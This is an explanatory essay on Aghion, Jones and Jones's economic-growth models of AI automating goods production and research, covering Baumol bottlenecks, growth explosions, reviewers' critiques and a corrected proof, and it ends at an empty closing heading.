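# Aghion, Jones and Jones on artificial intelligence in the production of goods and ideas

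## The paper's question and its model of automated goods production

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) is a paper in economic theory by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin F. Jones and Charles I. Jones. They study how economic growth, and the split of income between workers and the owners of capital, change as machines take over more of the tasks that people used to do. They treat artificial intelligence as the latest stage of an automation that has been going on for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. Their assumptions about future automation therefore have to be consistent with the effects it has already had.

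Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote the paper for the first conference on the economics of AI, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held in Toronto in September 2017. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recall in their *Introduction* to the conference volume that the organisers asked some 30 economists to map out the next 20 years of research and left them free to speculate. The programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists the paper's presentation on 14 September, with Patrick Francois of the University of British Columbia as discussant. The NBER issued the text in October as Working Paper 23928, and the University of Chicago Press published it in 2019 as chapter 9 of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*. The printed chapter has several misprints, including one that reverses the sign of the most important parameter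 in the goods model. Aghion, Jones and Jones keep a corrected copy online.

Aghion, of the Collège de France and the London School of Economics, had worked on the theory of creative destruction, in which growth comes from new products that drive old ones off the market. He and Peter Howitt published a mathematical model of it in 1992, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded the two of them half of the 2025 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for the theory. Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University, had argued in 2009 that inventors have more and more to learn before they can add anything new. Charles Jones, of Stanford University, had studied since the 1990s how the supply of ideas depends on the number of people looking for them. The paper's range reflects this mix of backgrounds. Besides its formal models, it includes a long informal discussion of how AI might change competition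 between firms, their internal organisation and the wages they pay.

### Ideas, researchers and two stable facts

Growth theorists usually trace lasting growth in income per person to ideas, because any number of workers can use an idea at once, whereas each of them needs a separate machine. The equation for the flow of new ideas is the idea production function. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified an earlier version by Paul Romer, and economists now often write the result as

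new ideas per year = R^λ × A^φ

where R is research effort and A is the existing stock of ideas. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how the stock of ideas affects the finding of new ones. If φ is above zero, past discoveries help today's researchers; if it is below zero, the easy discoveries have gone and each new one takes more work.

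If φ = 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep the stock of ideas growing at a constant percentage rate indefinitely, and more researchers make growth permanently faster. Jones rejected this assumption because it did not fit the record of the industrial countries. If φ is below 1, the long-run growth rate of ideas equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by 1 − φ. Growth then fades towards zero if the number of researchers is fixed. Lasting growth therefore needs ever more researchers, which ultimately requires a growing population. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth.

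φ appears to be low in the American data. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research effort by spending on research and other intellectual property, adjusted for the wages of highly educated workers. They found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had not risen, and that the yield per unit of research effort had fallen by a factor of 41. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses evidence of this kind to derive a φ of about −2 for the US economy, assuming λ = 1. At that value, each time the stock of ideas doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times as many researchers. American research effort actually grew by 4.3 percent a year, which would support growth in ideas of only about 1.4 percent a year.

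This number is rough because it depends on the choice of λ and compares American research with American productivity, although ideas cross borders. Estimates for individual technologies can also be very different. Jones's estimate for the density of computer chips amounts to a φ of about 0.8. But all of these values are below 1, as the semi-endogenous argument requires.

If machines could do research, population growth might matter less, and the second half of the paper covers that possibility and the explosive growth it could bring. The first half sets aside how new ideas arise and covers the use of machines to produce ordinary goods and services. This automation is hard to reconcile with two facts that Nicholas Kaldor pointed out in 1961, that growth rates and the capital share (the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital) are both fairly stable over long periods. Both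 facts hold well for the United States through most of the twentieth century, while machines were taking over one kind of work after another.

Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation, from which Aghion and colleagues start, does not reproduce that record. In it the economy makes its output from many tasks. Labour does the tasks that nobody has yet automated, and capital does the rest. Zeira combines the tasks in the so-called Cobb-Douglas form, in which each task takes a fixed share of spending whatever happens to its price. Total output is then

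Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

with K for capital, L for labour and α (alpha) for the share of spending that goes to automated tasks. That share is also the capital share. Long-run growth in output per worker comes to g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A, because extra output pays for extra capital, which produces more output again. Suppose g is 1 percent. With a third of the economy automated, growth is 1.5 percent a year; with half it is 2 percent, and with two thirds it is 3 percent. Two centuries of automation should have pushed up the growth rate and the capital share together, and they did not.

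Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had already proposed one solution. People may invent new tasks for labour as quickly as machines take over old ones, which would keep the automated fraction constant. Aghion and colleagues instead keep the list of tasks fixed and change how the tasks combine in production.

### Tasks that substitute poorly for one another

The change rests on an observation William Baumol made in 1967. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and later manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly, such as many services, grow. When food gets cheaper, people don't eat much more of it, so they spend a smaller share of their income on it. A string quartet performance or a school class still takes about as many hours of work as before, so it becomes expensive by comparison. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

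To build it in, the authors add up the tasks as follows:

Y = A × (sum of X_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

X_i is the amount done of task i, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one task can replace another. This is usually measured by the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ = −1, the elasticity is one half. If one task then becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers increase their relative use of it by only about 5 percent, so they spend less on it relative to the other. The elasticity is below one whenever ρ is below zero. Tasks are then weak links, meaning that a shortage of one limits total output, however abundant the others are.

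Let β (beta) be the fraction of tasks that capital can do. Capital spreads evenly over those tasks, K/β to each, and labour over the remainder, L/(1 − β) to each. With ρ = −1 and A set to 1, the production function shortens to something one can work out on paper:

1/Y = β²/K + (1 − β)²/L

Take one unit of labour and nine of capital, with half of all tasks automated. Then let machines take over another tenth of the tasks, and after that let the capital stock double. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

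| | Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 9 | 3.6 | 10% |
| After more automation | 60% | 9 | 5.0 | 20% |
| After capital doubles | 60% | 18 | 5.6 | 11% |

Automation doubles the capital share, but the accumulation of capital then reverses almost all of the gain. With twice as much capital, the automated tasks become plentiful and their price drops. Total spending on them falls because they cannot replace the tasks that labour does. Whether the capital share rises therefore depends on whether newly automated tasks raise it faster than the falling price of already automated tasks lowers it. In Zeira's version, falling prices had no effect on shares, so the capital share could only go up.

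By the same arithmetic, automation in this model acts like an increase in the number of workers, which economists call labour-augmenting progress. This surprised Aghion, Jones and Jones, since one would expect automation to act like an improvement in capital. When β rises from 50 to 60 percent, workers are concentrated on fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets more labour. The effect on output is the same as that of a workforce 56 percent larger. Capital is spread over more tasks, as if the stock were 31 percent smaller. Output rises on balance so long as each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. If ρ were above zero, meaning that tasks replace one another easily, the result would reverse and automation would augment capital.

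This matters because a theorem Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 implies that an economy can combine steady growth with stable income shares only if its technical progress is, on balance, labour-augmenting. Taken literally, the condition is odd, since real technical progress consists largely of better machines rather than changes to workers themselves. The model resolves this puzzle because machines that take over tasks have, in the aggregate, the same effect as labour-augmenting progress. Philip Trammell, one of two economists who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal in 2023, thinks this resolution is good enough to put the model into all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory.

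### Steady growth with nearly every task automated

If each year machines take over a constant fraction θ (theta) of the tasks that people still do, the automated share β approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Aghion and colleagues simulate such an economy, starting with no automation. Its growth settles at 2 percent a year and its capital share levels off at around one third.

A few convenient values reproduce both numbers. Suppose ρ = −1, θ is 1 percent a year, the economy saves 21 percent of its output, and 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year. The workforce and A are constant.

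The fraction of tasks left to labour, 1 − β, shrinks by 1 percent a year. Because this fraction enters the production function squared, labour becomes 2 percent more effective every year, which sets the long-run growth rate. Capital eventually grows at the same 2 percent. To sustain that, saving has to cover both the growth of the capital stock and its wear, which together come to 7 percent of the stock. Saving 21 percent of output is enough when the stock is three times annual output. Once β is close to 1, the capital share in this example is output divided by capital, or one third. The general formula is (s/(g + δ))^ρ, where s is the saving rate, g the growth rate of output and δ (delta) the rate of wear.

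After 100 years machines do 63 percent of the tasks, after 300 years 95 percent, and after 500 years more than 99 percent. People do the few tasks that remain and still receive about two thirds of all income. Since the number of people has not changed, their wages also grow at 2 percent a year. Their tasks are the weak links, because the economy cannot do without them and no amount of cheap capital can replace them. Sectors automated early, such as farming, shrink steadily as a share of the economy. The automated part as a whole keeps its one-third share only because newly automated tasks keep joining it.

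Aghion, Jones and Jones note, crediting Pascual Restrepo, that if θ is too high relative to the saving rate, the capital share goes to one. In the example, the threshold is about 8 percent a year. At that rate, labour becomes 16 percent more effective each year, which is also the fastest that capital can grow when the economy saves 21 percent of output and 5 percent of the capital stock wears out annually. Above the threshold, capital becomes the scarce factor and receives all income.

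The more serious restriction is that automation must be the only technical change. A must stay constant, so machines take over new tasks but never get better at the old ones. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this too extreme and mention the plough, the tractor, the combine harvester and satellite guidance, each of which improved on a job that machines or animals were already doing. If A keeps growing in the worked example, the capital share becomes output divided by the product of A and capital, and it drifts towards zero.

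Aghion, Jones and Jones try several ways to restore balanced growth. It returns if improvements in machines raise the effectiveness of capital at exactly the rate at which automation dilutes it, though this would seem to be a coincidence. In another simulation, A grows by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to hold the capital share constant for 150 years. Growth then accelerates, because as β rises, more of the growth in capital feeds back into output. In the last simulation, automation switches on and off every 30 years while A grows at 0.4 percent. This can produce a spell of slow growth with a high capital share, a little like the United States in the years before the paper. Trammell objects that an irregular input yields an irregular output and that the exercise distracts from the cleaner result, which seems fair. Aghion, Jones and Jones themselves say that other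 parameter values would produce a wide range of other paths.

The model also does not explain why θ should be constant. Aghion, Jones and Jones take the pace of automation as given, because a theory of it could make the capital share rise or fall depending on details they had no firm views about.

### The fixed saving rate

Seth Benzell, the other reviewer for The Unjournal, objects instead to the assumption, used throughout the paper, that people save a constant fraction of their income. He sees no good grounds for it in either of the standard theories of saving. In his own work with colleagues, young people save from their wages and old people spend their savings. Automation moves income from the young to the old and so reduces total saving, in some cases so much that later generations end up poorer than they would have been without automation. A model with a fixed saving rate cannot produce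 this outcome.

In the worked example, if saving dropped from 21 to 14 percent of output, long-run growth would still be 2 percent, since it comes from the shrinking number of tasks left to labour. But the capital stock would settle at twice annual output instead of three times, the capital share would rise to one half, and output would run 25 percent below its former path. The growth rate would fall only if saving fell below 7 percent. Benzell's mechanism would also weaken by itself in the balanced case, because labour's share stops falling at around two thirds and the young still have income to save from. The objection therefore does more damage to the paper's claims about living standards and income shares than to its result on steady growth. In their reply of February 2023, the authors agreed with both reviewers' points.

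### Capital shares and robots

Aghion and colleagues briefly present American industry data showing that the capital share rose in many sectors, including agriculture, construction, chemicals, computers, motor vehicles, telecommunications, and wholesale and retail trade. The main exceptions were education, health care and government, where it was flat or rose only slightly since 1990. In transport equipment manufacturing, the heaviest user of industrial robots, the share rose in the United States, France, Germany and Spain but fell in Italy and Britain.

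As a more direct check, Aghion, Jones and Jones compare the change in each American industry's capital share between 2004 and 2014 with the change in its stock of robots relative to its output, and find hardly any correlation. In a more formal study of the years 1993 to 2007, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels also found no systematic link between robots and income shares, although industries that adopted robots did raise their output per worker. Aghion, Jones and Jones list other forces that move capital shares, including the growth of very large firms, higher mark-ups and weaker unions, and they draw no firm conclusion.

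Their reviewers disagree about how to read the record. Trammell thinks it supports the model, because the capital share and the ratio of capital to output have risen together over the long run. On the conventional view, this means that capital replaces labour easily, which conflicts with a good deal of other evidence. In the model, the two can rise together even though capital and labour substitute poorly, because automation is also raising the capital share. Benzell doubts that the capital share has risen. He thinks that what statisticians record as capital income is partly pure profit, and that the share going to physical capital may have been falling.

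The robot data cannot settle this. A flat relation between robots and capital shares could mean that new automation and falling prices cancelled out, or that robots were still too few to matter. In 2014 the motor industry accounted for more than 56 percent of new industrial robots, which leaves little variation among the other industries to learn from.

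## What happens when research itself is automated

In the goods model, the stock of ideas A either stays constant or grows at a given rate. Aghion and colleagues then apply the same task model to the production of ideas. They give examples of research tasks that machines already do, including ordering supplies, analysing data, solving equations and sequencing genomes.

To keep this second model simple, they assume that people make all the goods, so that Y = A × L, and that machines work only in research. The idea production function becomes

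new ideas per year = A^φ × [(B × K)^ρ + (C × S)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where S is the number of researchers, K is capital, and β now stands for the share of research tasks that machines do. The exponent λ for duplicated work is 1. The terms B = β^((1−ρ)/ρ) and C = (1−β)^((1−ρ)/ρ) carry over the two effects of automation from the goods model: as β rises, C rises and B falls towards 1. With ρ = −1, C is simply 1/(1−β)².

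### A single wave of automation

Suppose machines take over another tenth of research tasks, so that β rises from 50 to 60 percent and stays there. C rises from 4 to 6.25. Capital per researcher keeps increasing in a growing economy, so researchers eventually become the scarce input, and the flow of new ideas approaches A^φ × C × S. The automation then has the same effect as adding 56 percent more researchers, just as automation in the goods model has the same effect as adding workers.

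If φ is below 1, a one-time increase of this kind speeds up growth temporarily and raises the level of ideas permanently, but it does not change the long-run growth rate. The faster growth would last only if φ were 1. If φ is −2, the value that Jones derived from American data, the stock of ideas ends up 16 percent above its former path. If φ is 0.5, the stock ends up at 2.4 times that path.

The result also depends on research tasks being weak links. With an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, the same wave of automation would raise growth permanently, because capital, which people can accumulate, would become permanently more important in research. The gain can be small: with φ at −2 and a population growing by 1 percent a year, raising the automated share from 20 to 50 percent lifts long-run growth from 0.36 to 0.40 percent. With an elasticity above one, capital can do research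 without any people, and growth explodes under fairly general conditions even if automation stops. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason for focusing on ρ below zero.

### Steady automation and its limit

If machines instead take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks every year, C grows without end, at the rate g_C = −θ(1 − ρ)/ρ. Long-run growth in ideas is then

g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ)

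where g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Without automation, g_C is zero and the formula is the ordinary semi-endogenous one. Take ρ = −1, θ = 1 percent, φ = 0.5 and researchers growing by 1 percent a year. Then g_C is 2 percent, and growth goes from 2 percent a year without automation to 6 percent with it. Even a constant number of researchers would support growth of 4 percent, since the same people would work on an exponentially shrinking list of tasks.

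The formula holds only if researchers remain the scarce input, a condition the paper gives in a footnote. This requires capital per person to grow faster than C. Capital grows in line with output, and output per person grows in line with ideas, so g_A has to exceed g_C. It does in the example, where g_A is 6 percent and g_C is 2 percent. Aghion and colleagues note that the condition holds if φ is above zero, but they don't work out what happens when it fails.

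The formula does not hold at φ = −2. It would give growth of 1 percent, which is below the 2 percent growth of C, so capital becomes the scarce input and the flow of ideas approaches A^φ × K. If the whole population grows by 1 percent a year, capital grows at g_A plus 1 percent. Steady growth then requires 3 × g_A = g_A + 1 percent, so g_A is 0.5 percent. Without any automation it would be 0.33 percent. Research automation therefore raises long-run growth by about a sixth of a percentage point, compared with four points under the first set of numbers.

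Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, arrive at the same two numbers for research in which capital can fully replace people. Automating research gradually, at 1 percent a year, therefore already produces as much long-run growth as automating it completely. At φ = −2, raising the automation rate θ above a quarter of a percent a year adds nothing to long-run growth, because people still make all the goods, including the machines that research needs. If the population were constant, growth would eventually fall to zero however fast research was automated. Trammell and Korinek do expect a temporary period of rapid growth while large amounts of capital move into research.

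In *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, Trammell (2023) objects that this part of the paper simply takes θ as given. Automation presumably results from technological progress, so more ideas should lead to more automation, which should lead to more ideas. Trammell points out that this loop would make growth explosive for some parameter values, and that the paper does not discuss this possibility.

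### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two ways growth could permanently depart from a steady rate. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Writers predicting a "singularity" have used the word for both types. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge seems to have had Type II in mind in 1993, while Ray Kurzweil's forecast for about 2045 looks like the start of a Type I explosion.

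A single equation can produce Type II. If A starts at 1 and grows each year by 0.02 × A^(1+φ), growth is 2 percent at first. With φ = 0, it stays at 2 percent. With φ = 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to A, reaching 4 percent after 25 years and 20 percent after 45, and A becomes infinite after 50. With φ = 0.1, A becomes infinite after 500 years, but the acceleration would be hard to notice for a long time. After the first 50 years, growth would have risen from 2 to only 2.2 percent.

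The distinction is useful even if output can never become infinite. As Trammell observes, exponential growth cannot go on forever either, and the two types indicate how sharply growth would accelerate before it reached some limit left out of the model.

However, the mathematics of Type II requires feedback without delay. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers improvement that comes in separate rounds, as when engineers use one machine to design the next. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite at any date. If the φ = 1 example above proceeds in yearly rounds, A is about 18 after 50 years instead of infinite, although it passes a million seven years later. A true singularity requires the rounds to shorten towards zero so quickly that infinitely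 many fit into a finite time. Ord therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal outcome of such feedback. The practical difference may be small, since growth to a million is already explosive.

### Complete automation of goods or of research

The paper contains four examples of explosions. In the first, a Type I explosion, machines take over every task in making goods, while ideas continue to grow at a given rate g. Output no longer depends on labour and equals A × K. Its growth rate is g + sA − δ, with the saving rate s and the rate of wear δ as before, and this rises for as long as A does. With the saving rate of 21 percent and the wear of 5 percent from the earlier example, capital starting at three times annual output, and g at 1 percent, growth is 3 percent at first, 10 percent after 70 years and 24 percent after 140.

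Trammell adds that ideas do not have to grow exponentially for this. A constant number of human researchers is enough, because the stock of ideas still rises without limit, though ever more slowly. The explosion may be very gradual, however. With φ at −2, A grows in the long run like the cube root of time, so the economy must reach eight times its current age for A to double. Type I includes both this case and the much faster one above.

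In the second example, people produce the goods and research is fully automated. New ideas per year are then K × A^φ. More ideas raise output, part of the output becomes capital, and the capital produces more ideas. Because capital tends to rise with ideas, the system behaves much like the single equation for A, and growth is Type II if φ is above zero. Aghion and colleagues show this by multiplying the growth rate of ideas by that of capital. With suitable units and no depreciation, the product is A^φ. Ideas eventually grow faster than capital, so their growth rate must exceed the square root of the product, A^(φ/2). Growth at a rate of A^(φ/2) would be enough to make A infinite at a finite date.

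If φ is below zero, the second example yields no explosion. At φ = −2, the case worked out above, growth settles at half the rate of population growth. Automating research alone is therefore the more explosive of the two changes if φ is positive, but much the weaker if φ is as low as the aggregate American data suggest.

### Partial automation

In the first two examples machines must do every task in the sector concerned, because with ρ below zero a single remaining human task eventually holds everything back. The third example assumes an elasticity of exactly one in both goods and research, the Cobb-Douglas form that Zeira used. Output is A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α), and new ideas are proportional to K^β × A^φ. Here α and β are the automated shares of tasks in goods and in research, and σ (sigma) measures how strongly ideas raise output. The numbers of workers and researchers are constant. A Type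 II explosion follows if

γ = σβ/[(1 − α)(1 − φ)] is greater than 1.

Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents γ (gamma) as the strength of a feedback loop. If ideas increase by 1 percent, capital eventually rises by σ/(1 − α) percent. If capital increases by 1 percent, ideas eventually rise by β/(1 − φ) percent. With σ = 1, φ = −2 and three quarters of tasks automated in both sectors, 1 percent more ideas leads to 4 percent more capital, and this leads back to 1 percent more ideas. The loop exactly sustains itself. Above 75 percent it amplifies, and below 75 percent it dies away. The threshold moves with φ as follows, always with σ = 1:

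| φ | Share needed, if equal in goods and research | Share needed in goods, with research fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 33% | none |
| 0 | above 50% | any above zero |
| −2 | above 75% | above 67% |
| −5 | above 86% | above 83% |

The right-hand column includes the second example as a special case, because when φ is positive, goods production does not need to be automated at all. For lower values of φ, goods production matters more than research. If φ were −2 and machines did a third of goods tasks, roughly the present capital share, γ would reach only one half even if every research task were automated.

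These thresholds apply when the elasticity is exactly one, which Trammell and Korinek call an edge case. If the elasticity is even slightly below one, no share short of 100 percent is enough. The 75 percent in the table is therefore not a forecast of how much automation an explosion would take, and it would be wrong to compare it with counts of the tasks AI systems can do today.

### The faulty proof and its replacement

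The published proof of the third example is wrong. It again multiplies the two growth rates together, then simplifies the result to conclude that ideas grow at least as fast as A^((γ−1)/2). In the last step, labelled as collecting terms, the exponents add up to σ + α + β + φ − 3, not γ − 1. In the paper's illustration, α, β and φ are all one half. With σ = 1, the sum is −0.5 where the proof has +1, and a negative exponent sets no useful lower limit on growth.

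Trammell found the mistake and wrote a correct proof, which Aghion and colleagues credit in their annotated copy of the chapter. The copy also points to a shorter proof. Jones had suspected that a cleaner argument existed and gave the problem to the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. The model's answer replaces capital K with k = K^(1−α) and ideas A with a = A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Ignoring depreciation, k then increases at a rate proportional to a^n, and a increases at a rate proportional to k^m, where m × n = γ.

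Eliminating k shows that a increases at a rate at least proportional to a^η, with η = m(n + 1)/(m + 1). As in the one-variable example, a becomes infinite in finite time if η is above 1, and simple algebra shows that η is above 1 exactly when γ is. Wear on capital does not change this threshold, because near the explosion it is small compared with new investment. The paper's result is therefore correct, although its original proof is invalid.

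### Complete automation of both

Trammell draws a stronger conclusion from the third example than the paper does. As the automated share of goods production approaches 100 percent, 1 − α approaches zero and γ grows without limit, whatever the value of φ. If machines can do all the work in both goods and research, a Type II explosion follows however quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell thinks this could have been the paper's headline result and regrets that it is never quite stated. Trammell and Korinek confirm the result and find that, once goods production is fully automated, the explosion requires only that capital have some share in research, not that research be fully automated.

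φ stops mattering when machines do everything because each doubling of the stock of ideas speeds up the next. Suppose φ is −2. In the long run, capital then has to grow sixteenfold for ideas to double. But when ideas double, machines also build further machines twice as fast, so the next sixteenfold increase takes half as long. If the first round took 20 years, the following ones would take 10, 5 and 2.5, and the whole infinite series would take 40. A lower φ makes each round longer, but the rounds still shorten in the same way. In the second example, people made the machines, so capital could not speed up its own production like this.

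### Self-improving intelligence

Futurists usually describe a different sequence, in which an AI first improves itself and the effects on the economy follow. The fourth example models this sequence by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones, each with its own level of productivity. Cognitive productivity increases at a rate equal to its current level raised to the power 1 + ω (omega). This equation has the same form as the earlier one-variable equation, so intelligence becomes infinite in finite time if ω is above zero.

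Infinite intelligence need not make output infinite. It would be enough if production could do without physical tasks, but Aghion and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that these tasks are essential. In that case, the direct effect on production may be modest. A superintelligent AI could also raise output through research, if it can find ways to make physical work more productive. Aghion and colleagues model this by letting physical productivity grow in proportion to some positive power of cognitive productivity, and they conclude that physical productivity must explode too.

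They warn that both equations are particular choices and may well be wrong. With capital and labour held constant, the second makes physical productivity infinite along with intelligence only if the power is at least ω, not merely positive. If ω is 1 and the power is one half, productivity is still finite when intelligence becomes infinite, because the final period of very rapid growth is too short to add much.

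## How bottlenecks can hold growth down

After their examples of explosive growth, Aghion and colleagues give four reasons why growth might not explode. People may remain necessary for some tasks, good ideas may run out, physical law may stop some machines from improving, and rapid innovation may destroy the profits that pay for research. They discuss the first three in a few paragraphs each and build a separate model for the last.

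### Tasks that machines cannot do

If the elasticity of substitution is below one, a single essential task that only people can do rules out an explosion in growth. Aghion and colleagues called the question of whether AI could ever perform all essential cognitive tasks "widely debated" and did not take a side. If it can't, automation may still raise growth, but the explosions that need no labour can't happen.

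There is less room to doubt an explosion in AI capabilities now than when Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence that the explosion is already happening.

However, a computer can't check most research the way it can check a mathematical proof. Research also includes work that faster thinking does not replace, such as running experiments.

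Experiments in AI research need computing power. If researchers can easily replace it, a large number of AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. If they can't, the supply of chips would limit them. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, using data on four leading AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. In their basic specification, the two inputs are substitutes, but they become complements once the specification allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The answer therefore depends on how one measures research input, and the sample of four laboratories is small.

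Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a simpler example of a task left to people. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. The example illustrates how weak links work, but it is not evidence that people will keep doing this task.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Fully automating research does not help much if little is left to discover. In the one-variable equation for self-improvement, growth accelerates only if φ is above zero. If φ is below zero, growth slows as ideas accumulate. Aghion and colleagues name two possible causes of a low φ, and AI might remove only one of them.

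Benjamin Jones argues that inventors have more and more to learn, a problem he calls the burden of knowledge. This limit comes from human minds and lifespans, so an AI that can take in far more of what is already known may escape it.

Fishing out means that researchers find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones. This would apply to any researcher, human or not. Aghion, Jones and Jones write that AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond". Fishing out could slow an AI's self-improvement as much as it slows other technology.

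The American estimate of φ = −2 does not separate the two causes, and how much each contributes could greatly affect growth. In the earlier example, with research fully automated, people making all goods and the population growing 1 percent a year, ideas grew 0.5 percent a year at φ = −2. They would grow 1 percent a year at −1 and 2 percent at −0.5. If the burden of knowledge accounts for most of the low estimate, research by AI would be much more productive than the historical record suggests.

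Aghion and colleagues also speculate that AI might make ideas easier to find by combining existing ones in new ways and opening up new lines of products, but they offer no estimate. Trammell showed that if machines do everything in both goods production and research, growth explodes at any value of φ. In that case, fishing out would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

### Tasks limited by physical law

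A task can be fully automated and still improve very little. Aghion and colleagues compare computers with power plants. Colossus, a British code-breaking machine of 1943, made 500,000 calculations a second, and the fastest computer of 2016 made about 180 billion times as many. Power plants have improved only modestly, and Carnot's theorem limits how much heat they can turn into work. A plant that takes in heat at 1,500 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can convert at most 80 percent of it, and a more intelligent designer could not raise that limit.

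To see what such tasks do to total output, suppose all tasks have equal weight and start at the same level. Then let a fraction q of them become infinitely productive. With ρ below zero, an infinite amount of a task contributes nothing to the sum in the production function, because infinity raised to a negative power is zero. The rest of the sum is 1 − q of what it was. Output therefore rises by a factor of

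(1 − q)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = −1, this is 2 if half the tasks become infinitely productive and 100 if 99 percent do.

This calculation keeps all workers and machines on their original tasks, but a task with infinite productivity needs hardly any of them. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/(1 − q) times as much input, and output rises by the same factor on top of the earlier gain. The table compares the results with and without this move, at elasticities of 0.5 (ρ = −1) and 0.2 (ρ = −4).

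| Share of tasks made infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.5, inputs stay | Elasticity 0.5, inputs move | Elasticity 0.2, inputs stay | Elasticity 0.2, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.005 | 1.026 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 3.2 | 316 |

All of these numbers are finite, so there is no Type II explosion, but many are enormous by historical standards. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make this objection to arguments from bottlenecks. They write that output could grow massively on the way to its new level even if regulation, or a preference for goods made by people, kept large parts of the economy unautomated. If a hundredfold increase took 30 years, growth would average nearly 17 percent a year.

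The cap also applies to output per unit of input, but an economy can build more machines. If machines do all the remaining tasks, output is proportional to capital. Suppose the economy saves 21 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and has a capital stock of three times annual output. It then grows 2 percent a year. If the same capital produced ten times as much, growth would be 65 percent a year, until land, energy or some other input that people cannot multiply ran short. Aghion and colleagues mention that growth could continue in this way. They also remark, more pessimistically, that there may not be much future growth at all, but that would require such a scarce input or a task that still needs people.

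They treat computing as a warning, because computers have become vastly faster while economic growth has not risen. In slides from May 2026, Jones makes the same point by noting that the number of transistors in a person's pocket has grown 100 million-fold since the early 1970s. Yet information technology accounts for only a few percent of American value added, so it resembles the first row of the table. Its history is therefore weak evidence about a technology that might cover half of all tasks or more.

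### Creative destruction

The fourth limit concerns incentives. A firm that invents a better product earns monopoly profits only until another firm improves on it. If AI makes innovations follow one another very quickly, those profits may be too small to justify the research. Aghion and colleagues claim in their appendix that, in the limiting case, this ends both human research and growth.

Their model has a fixed number of workers who choose between making goods and doing research. Each innovation takes two steps. First, a new general-purpose technology must arrive, at an average rate μ (mu) that AI can raise. Then people must invent a product that uses it. During this search, n workers do research. Once they find a product, everyone makes goods until the next technology arrives.

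Workers do research only if its expected reward matches the wage they could earn in production. This gives the condition

wage = h × G × [π₂ + μ × π₁/(r + h × n)]/(r + μ)

where h is the rate at which one researcher makes innovations, G is the factor by which an innovation raises productivity, and r is the interest rate. π₁ and π₂ are the monopolist's profits while research is going on and while everyone is making goods. Wages and profits are relative to the current level of technology.

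The chapter states that n obviously goes to zero as μ goes to infinity. The equation does not support this. As μ grows, the π₂ term becomes negligible and μ/(r + μ) approaches 1, which leaves

wage = h × G × π₁/(r + h × n)

This condition is the same as in the ordinary model of creative destruction that opens the same appendix, where new technologies need no separate first step. If people do research in that model, they also do it here, and growth approaches that model's rate rather than zero.

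A numerical example shows the same thing. In it, each innovation raises productivity by 20 percent, the interest rate is 5 percent, profits equal the wage bill, and the whole workforce would make one innovation every four years on average if everyone did research. If a new general-purpose technology takes ten years to arrive on average, 82 percent of workers do research during the research phase, and growth averages 1.2 percent a year. If it takes one year, the figures are 51 percent and 2.0 percent. If it arrives immediately, they are 45 percent and 2.1 percent.

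Faster AI therefore discourages human research, as Aghion and colleagues argue, but it doesn't reduce it to zero. People still need time to complete the second step, so if almost nobody did research, a successful inventor would keep the market for a very long time. The prospect of those profits would draw workers back into research.

According to the appendix, growth could become explosive again if machines could also take the second step. Creative destruction is therefore an objection only to partial automation, and a weak one on the printed equations. Elsewhere in the chapter, Aghion and colleagues suggest a different danger, that AI may help rivals copy a new product so quickly that its inventor earns almost nothing. Their model leaves out imitation, so the failure of its limiting result is not evidence against that idea.

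### Measuring the weak links

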